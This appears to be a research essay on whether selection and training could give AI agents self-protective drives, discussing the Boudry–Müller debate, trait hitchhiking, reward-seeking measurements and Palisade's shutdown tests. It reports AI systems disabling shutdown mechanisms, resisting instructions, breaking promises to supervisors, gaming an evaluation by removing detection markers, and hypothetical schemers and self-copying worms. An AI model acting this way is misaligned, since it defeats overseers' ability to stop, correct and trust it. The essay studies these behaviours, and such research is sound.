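The Darwin Gödel Machine takes a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version of it, and tests the result. Boudry calls this breeding because people chose the tests. But *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) describes a descendant agent that was supposed to stop claiming to have used tools it hadn't used. It got a perfect score by removing the markers that researchers used to detect the false claims. This doesn't show a survival drive, but it does show that people can control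 how agents are scored without controlling what evolves.

Boudry concedes that selection by behaviour carries risks, but replies that dog breeders managed for millennia without knowing genetics. Breeders, however, could watch their dogs in everyday life for years. Developers who test an AI system for a short time before releasing many copies are less likely to see rare behaviour.

Müller and colleagues also argue that deception, whether it evolved or came from training, could give AI systems leverage over people and help them gain the ability to replicate. They cite laboratory tests in which AI systems copied themselves. Boudry answers that a language model trained on human writing can appear deceptive without having anything to gain. He thinks real deception, in the biological sense, requires a deceiver whose future copies depend on the outcome.

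That distinction matters more for explaining the behaviour than for predicting what happens next. If a model's deceptive output led someone to run more copies of it, and those copies behaved the same way, the output would have started to affect the model's spread. Boudry expects the opposite, because AI companies retrain models they catch deceiving people.

### How each side uses viruses and digital organisms

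Müller and colleagues say that selfish replication in ecosystems "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in simple systems. Tierra and Avida are two of their main examples, according to *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*, a summary of their paper in The Brighter Side of News.

These experiments show that parasites and cheats can evolve without anyone rewarding them, though not reliably. Ray's rules made parasitism possible in Tierra, whereas Coreworld stopped developing and Sperl's programs became identical clones. In Avida, some organisms evolved to sacrifice themselves for relatives. The defences that evolved in these worlds were narrow, and none amounted to a standing drive to survive.

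Boudry relies on computer viruses, which he calls the closest analogue to feral AI. He says virus writers and defenders have competed for decades without a truly catastrophic result. But he and Friederich had called most viruses marginal cases of evolution, and programmers wrote nearly all of the viruses' new defences, so we can't infer from this history how defenders would fare against programs that evolved their own defences.

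Worms such as Conficker and Mozi show that software can be very hard to eradicate even if it doesn't evolve. Both fit Boudry's expectation that feral AI would be a continuing nuisance, but neither could devise a new way to spread when an old one failed.

Boudry accepts Müller and colleagues' comparison with antibiotics, in which an imperfect attempt to remove evolving AI would favour the variants best at evading it. The comparison holds only if some variants can survive the attempt and pass on the traits that let them do so. File viruses had no such variants, so they faded after Windows 3.1 arrived.

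Boudry is also reassured by biology, since parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. The Brighter Side of News reports a counterexample from Müller and colleagues. Early photosynthetic bacteria filled the atmosphere with oxygen, making much of the planet hostile to existing organisms. They did this as a side effect of growing, and didn't depend on the organisms they harmed. Whether feral AI would be more like a parasite or those bacteria would depend on how much it needed people.

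### What remains in dispute

Both sides think that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, that breeding differs from it in important ways, and that governments should restrict self-replicating AI agents. Boudry finds it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, either by accident or because someone releases it. He disagrees with Müller and colleagues mainly about how close that is and how bad it would be.

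Some of the disagreement is about values. Müller and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle and say that society should act on the worst outcomes that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that this ignores the benefits people lose when they reject a technology, as he thinks happened with nuclear energy. Other points are open to evidence:

| Question | Müller and colleagues | Boudry | Evidence that would help |
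|---|---|---|---|
| Does selecting for ability weaken control? | Probably | Not by itself | Whether more capable models resist correction more often after similar training |
| Can developers weed out unwanted traits? | Not reliably | Well enough so far | How often testers miss traits that other researchers have planted |
| Do many independent users favour selfish AI? | They may | Their aims differ too much | Which modified models people copy and keep, and why |
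| Is unsupervised evolution close? | Close enough to act now | No | Whether copies can obtain computers, pass on changes and keep reproducing without help |

In another letter to PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) propose a way to investigate the last question. They would assess whether a system can start new copies, pass on lasting changes, generate variants, face selection among them, and act on its surroundings through tools such as web browsers and cloud computers. They would also have developers keep records of descent, including changes to a system's instructions, memory and tools, to help investigators work out whether a self-protective feature came from a programmer, a training run or selection among copies.

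## Self-protective behaviour in trained AI agents and how to explain it

Lineage records can distinguish training from selection only if the two are different processes. Gradient descent usually adjusts a single model, whereas natural selection needs a population, but under some conditions the two processes give the same result.

Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, proved this for a single neural network that changes at random. Each mutation shifts all of the network's parameters slightly. A mutation that reduces the loss, a measure of the network's errors, always stays. One that raises the loss by Δ*U* stays with probability *e*^(−*β*Δ*U*), so a larger *β* makes it less likely to stay. If the mutations are small enough, the network follows the same path on average as it would under gradient descent with a learning rate of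 *βσ*²/2, where *σ* is the typical size of a mutation.

Suppose the loss rises by 1 for each unit increase in one number, *β* is 1, and every mutation moves that number up or down by 0.1. A downward move is always kept, while an upward move is kept about 90 percent of the time. On average, the number therefore falls by about 0.0048 per mutation. Gradient descent at the matching learning rate would lower it by 0.005.

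So gradient descent can produce what blind mutation and a test would produce, even though it calculates its changes. But the proof covers a single network with no competitors. Whitelam and colleagues point out that more complicated schemes, such as mutating a population of communicating networks, don't correspond to simple gradient descent.

### What copying the winners can bring out

Population-based training combines the two processes. It trains several models in parallel by ordinary means. At intervals it overwrites the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this copying step changes what models learn when the reward stays the same.

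In one test, a very simple learner repeatedly chose to cooperate or defect, and its reward depended on its current choice and its previous one.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Each defection adds half a point to the current round's score and subtracts a full point from the next round's. A learner that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers set the learners to maximise only the current round's score, so the intended behaviour was to defect.

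Learners trained in the ordinary way defected, but under population-based training they often cooperated. Ordinary training had kept the incentive to cooperate "hidden", meaning that the learners behaved as if it didn't exist. Cooperation was more common with larger populations, which are more likely to include an unusual cooperator for the algorithm to copy. More frequent copying also increased cooperation.

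Cooperating in this game means giving up reward now for a better position later. An agent that works to prevent its own shutdown might be making the same trade. An agent that cares only about its next reward has no reason to do this, but an outer process that copies whichever agents end up ahead could still favour the behaviour, even if nobody changes the reward.

A single learner can also reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues tried Q-learning, in which one learner estimates the average reward for each action. In three of five runs, the learner kept cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time. When it rarely changed its behaviour, it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. Its estimates therefore mixed up the effect of the current choice with the effect of the previous one.

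The researchers could mostly suppress cooperation by moving learners between copies of the environment, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next learner in that copy. Moving learners worked much less well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made the recommender better at predicting clicks but also made the simulated users' interests change faster and further. None of these learners faced shutdown, and all were tiny. The experiments show only that the training method can determine which incentives a system acts on.

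### Selection among one model's answers

Developers of language models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. A single model can give many different answers to the same prompt, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) treats those possible answers as the population.

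Let *s* be how strongly an answer shows some trait, and *T* the trait's average over everything the model might write. Let *ω* be an answer's probability after a training step divided by its probability before. The average of *ω* is 1, because the probabilities must still add up to 1. The change in the trait is then

Δ*T* = Cov(*ω*, *s*) + E[*ω*Δ*s*]

Hendrycks applied the Price equation to populations of agents, and this version applies it to answers. The first term is positive when training raises the probability of answers that show the trait. The second term measures changes in how strongly a given answer shows the trait. It is zero for any trait a reader can judge from the prompt and answer alone, because the same text shows the trait equally strongly whichever version of the model wrote it.

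Suppose half of an agent's attempts succeed, and one training step makes each success 1.2 times as probable and each failure 0.8 times as probable. If the agent evades an interruption in 6 percent of its successes and 2 percent of its failures, evasion rises from 4 percent of all attempts to 4.4 percent. This happens even if the grader never detects evasion, because evasion is more common in successes than in failures.

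Soubki and colleagues call this "trait hitchhiking" and produced a clear case of it. They trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt also included a hint suggesting an answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of the time, depending on the run. After 100 training steps, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The equation closely predicted how this deference grew.

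The simulations also confirmed a limit on any selection among existing variants. If no answer shows a trait, training can't make the trait more common, however well answers with it would score. The first instance has to come from somewhere else, such as imitation of human writing or a new plan the model works out.

Training therefore does involve selection, but the selection is among ways of responding. When an Avida organism loses its place on the grid, it leaves no more offspring. When a language model accepts a shutdown during a training attempt and gets a low score, the developers keep the model and adjust it, which makes that response less likely in later attempts.

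### Reward-seeking and other traits that training can favour

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* extends this idea from responses to whatever inside the model produces them. It argues that an internal pattern will gain influence if it causes behaviour that leads to the pattern being selected. Several very different motives would do equally well by that standard. A model might want reward for its own sake, have a collection of narrow habits that happen to score well, or be a "schemer", which wants something in the distant future and behaves well in training because it needs to be in use later to get it.

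A schemer would protect itself for instrumental reasons. Its good behaviour would earn the same reward as sincere good behaviour, so scoring alone couldn't remove the scheming. But the essay notes that a schemer might be tempted to copy itself elsewhere or attack at the wrong moment, and could lose influence if caught. The essay also predicts that models will keep many habits from their earlier training, because developers never optimise them perfectly for reward.

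Developers add another round of selection when they decide which models to release. They might test a model by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A reward-seeker would accept and reveal itself, while a model that wanted to remain in use would refuse. If developers then released only the models that refused, they might keep some that refused sincerely and some that refused in order to be kept. The essay argues this but does not measure how common either kind would be.

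*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence on reward-seeking, which it defines as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. Users usually want the same thing as the grader, so watching a model do what its grader wants doesn't show whether it is seeking reward. The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on invented documents that gave them opposite beliefs. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

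Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The researchers ran this experiment on versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it, believing the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
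|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model with only an urge to finish would have broken its promise about equally often under either belief. The later version evidently took its grader into account. The difference between the columns is more informative than the percentages, because the documents seem to have made both copies think more about honesty. In the earlier version, both rates fell well below their levels before the documents.

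Reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning.

Such differences may be partly due to how varied the training was. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to win out, even if it starts rare. For each tenfold drop in reward-seeking's starting probability, variety has to increase by roughly a constant factor to compensate. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general way to measure the training pressures behind a trait. It likewise predicts that, for a given amount of computing, varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

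If a model makes 10,000 attempts spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, a strategy that helps with only one kind has 100 chances to prove useful, while one that helps with every kind has 10,000. Avoiding interruptions would have a similar advantage if interruptions reduced the model's reward in many kinds of task.

Reward-seeking would not make a model protect itself as reliably as a survival drive would, because a model that wanted high scores would accept shutdown whenever it believed its grader rewarded acceptance. Højmark and colleagues acknowledge that a model might instead seek approval to avoid modification, and that their test can't distinguish this from wanting approval for its own sake.

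### What training would have to reward

Training favours self-protection only if some attempts include an act that prevents an interruption and those attempts tend to score better. Suppose an agent gets 1 point for finishing a task and nothing if someone stops it first. Evading the interruption then gains it 1 point. If the grader detects half of all evasions, it must subtract more than 2 points for each one it detects to make accepting the interruption the better choice. Giving full marks to agents that stop when told to would also remove the advantage, without the need to detect evasions.

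Inconsistent rewards would probably produce inconsistent behaviour. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an agent whose choices depend on what people have rewarded. Over many generations, the agent comes to choose its task in each situation about as often as people reward that choice. If people rewarded finishing the task in 30 percent of interruptions of a certain kind, such an agent would finish it in about 30 percent of them.

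This kind of reward could still teach an agent only to get past one type of interruption. To produce a general tendency to avoid being stopped, training would have to include many threats that had little in common except that they stopped the agent. Even then, the agent would have learned only to keep running until the end of a task. Training would favour protecting its weights, or making copies that outlast the task, only if doing so affected later scores or which versions developers kept.

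Selection for persistence would be clearest in a population where agents' own actions affected how many successors they left. Population-based training comes close if agents can influence the comparison that decides which of them are copied. So does a company that keeps the agents that are hardest to interrupt because those agents finish more work. A single reinforcement learning run usually doesn't come close, though it can produce agents that act in much the same way.

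### Six explanations for the same act

Suppose an agent stops a program that is about to shut it down, or stops another agent that is using up its computing time. At least six explanations are possible, and they lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | If the prompt changes | If the task changes | At different stages of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone instructed it to | The act stops when the instruction does | Little effect | Appears once the model follows instructions |
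| Training rewarded this act | The act may continue | Strongest in situations like those in training | Appears after the rewarded attempts |
| It has learned to finish tasks | The act stops if the prompt makes stopping part of the task | No act when no work remains | Grows with training that rewards finishing |
| It imitates human writing | Depends on the role or story that the prompt suggests | Can occur with no unfinished work | Present before reinforcement learning |
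| It reasons that its goal requires it | Depends on what the model believes shutdown would prevent | Occurs for any goal that shutdown threatens | Grows as the model gets better at planning |
| Selection favoured versions that lasted | A general drive survives rewording, but a narrow response may not | A general drive needs no task | Appears after self-protecting versions have left more successors |

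Some of these explanations can be true together, because some concern how the behaviour arose and others concern what produces it now. For example, reinforcement learning might reward a model for getting around obstacles, and the model might then work out how to avoid a shutdown, even if it had never encountered one before. Selection might also spread a tendency that first came from imitating stories about robots.

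Learned task completion and instrumental reasoning are especially hard to tell apart, since both depend on unfinished work. An experimenter could try to separate them by telling the agent that another system will finish the job equally well. An agent that cared only about the result would no longer need to keep running, but one that had learned a habit of finishing whatever it started might still resist shutdown. A survival drive would also make it resist, so the experimenter would then have to repeat the test with no task.

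To explain a model's action, it is more reliable to change one thing at a time and see whether the action changes than to ask the model for its reasons. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, but Højmark and colleagues note that this reasoning often doesn't match the final action, and that a model can act on a belief without mentioning it. Some models also recognise tests. When the researchers told models in the prompt what a grader preferred, some took this for a trap and sided with the users.

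### Palisade's shutdown tests

The best-known evidence on shutdown comes from Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities. In its experiments, models worked through a series of simple questions and learned partway through that requesting the next one would run a script that shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that a model counted as resisting if it still answered later questions.

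*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports on more than 100,000 trials that Palisade's researchers ran on thirteen language models. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes disabled the shutdown mechanism to finish their tasks. Even when explicitly told not to interfere with the mechanism, some disabled it in up to 97 percent of trials. Models differed greatly in how often they resisted, and the strength and clarity of the instruction also affected the rate.

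Nobody told the models to resist shutdown, so instructions can explain the results only indirectly, through the instruction to complete the questions. Assessing the remaining explanations requires a closer look at the prompts. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini 2.5 Pro's written reasoning and found a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. The model stopped resisting when they stated in the prompt that allowing shutdown took priority over the task, as did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

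That result is strong evidence against a survival drive strong enough to override clear instructions, at least in those three models. Only the stated priority changed. The questions, the tools and the threat of shutdown stayed the same, so a drive to keep running would have applied equally before and after the change.

The evidence is less decisive about instrumental reasoning. A model might recognise that it has to keep running to finish the questions, and still allow shutdown once it learns that stopping matters more. That would be instrumental self-preservation confined to one task. A model with a more general tendency to avoid shutdown might also allow it if it usually put instructions first. A test for the general tendency would have to give the model no task and no instruction about shutdown, and make resistance easy.

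Researchers from the two groups now largely agree that something like a drive to complete tasks, rather than an overall motive to survive, explains much of Palisade's result. They differ more over how worrying this is. An operator who needs to stop an agent quickly may not have given it a perfectly clear order of priorities beforehand, and resistance can get in the operator's way even if the agent is only trying to finish a task.

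*Revisiting the shutdown problem* accepts that the tests suggest some current systems resist shutdown in some situations, but says that most of the results for twelve of the thirteen models could be taken as evidence against widespread resistance. It also questions whether such tests support the much stronger claim that future systems will resist shutdown even when resisting would lead to an existential catastrophe.

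Palisade found that models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it appeared in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it appeared in the user's message. This remains puzzling, because models that gave priority to developers should have done the reverse. A possible explanation is that the models behaved as if they were still in training and treated the user's questions as the part that a grader would score.

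If so, the resistance would be closer to reward-seeking than to an interest in the questions. This fits what Højmark and colleagues found in the later version of o3, although the two experiments used different tasks and that version had no safety training. Researchers could test this by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about whether its grader rewards accepting shutdown. Resistance should differ sharply between the copies if it comes from seeking the grader's approval, and much less if it comes from a drive to finish the task.

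Palisade suspected that the resistance came from training. An earlier post, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, points out that models explore many strategies during training and learn to get around obstacles to their objectives. A model may treat a shutdown script as another such obstacle. Researchers could check this by running the same test on versions of a single model saved throughout its training. If resistance rose mainly while training rewarded finished tasks, that would support Palisade's explanation. If resistance was already present before reinforcement learning began, imitation would be the more likely explanation.

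### Behaviour that passes from one model to the next through text

Language models first learn by predicting text, much of it written by people who want to live and some of it about machines that refuse to be switched off. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, which discusses why AI behaviour may persist from one generation of models to the next, describes a more specific form of imitation. Experiments have found that models can learn from what people write about misaligned AI, infer that they are AIs themselves, and behave accordingly. Later training removes most, but not all, of the effect.

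Imitation can produce a self-protective act that has never helped any AI system to last. It would also explain resistance when the model had no task to finish and nothing to gain. An experimenter could test for imitation by changing how an event is described while keeping its consequences the same, for example by calling a shutdown routine maintenance instead of the end of an AI's life. A model that is planning towards a goal should respond the same way to both descriptions if it predicts the same effect on that goal.

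Later models can inherit behaviour from earlier ones through the same text. Forethought notes that developers deliberately train models on material that earlier models wrote, and that the internet contains much writing about how existing models behave. If a model resists shutdown and thousands of people discuss it, some of that discussion may enter its successors' training data.

This could meet Lewontin's three conditions if models differed in how much text they left behind and later models came to resemble them. But the behaviour that spread would be whatever people found most interesting to write about. Dramatic resistance might spread this way even if developers promptly withdrew every model that showed it. The behaviour would then outlast the models, much as MICE's lineage outlasted its copies.

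### Self-copying and AI-driven worms

The explanation for Müller and colleagues' laboratory examples of AI systems copying themselves depends largely on the prompt. If the prompt asks for a copy, success shows that the system can make one but is no evidence that it would do so unasked. A prompt that sets some other goal and mentions that the system will soon be deleted can reveal instrumental reasoning, but it also suggests a familiar story in which an AI escapes. Copying would be stronger evidence of a drive if it recurred across very different settings with no request, no threatened task and no hint that escape was expected.

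A system that copies itself once may also fail to start a lasting lineage. Suppose each attempt to make a working copy succeeds 20 percent of the time. If defenders remove a system after an average of four attempts, it leaves an average of 0.8 successors and its lineage eventually dies out. If it averages six attempts, it leaves 1.2 and the lineage tends to grow. A modest increase in ability or delay in removal can therefore turn a shrinking lineage into a growing one, even if what the system is trying to do stays the same.

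The worm prototype that Mogensen described in 2026 is initially a case of designed persistence, because people built it to spread. The AI model inside it may find ways of spreading that its builders never thought of, but these would still serve a goal the builders gave it, as with the robot that guards Dennett's sleeper.

Selection could also act among such a worm's copies if they inherited what earlier ones had learned. To test whether selection had produced a tendency to spread beyond the original instruction, researchers could withdraw that instruction from early and late copies in a contained run. Copies that spread only because of the instruction should stop. If late copies carried on and early ones didn't, the difference would have arisen along the lineage, and researchers could tell from the records of descent whether it had built up over many rounds or come from a single change.
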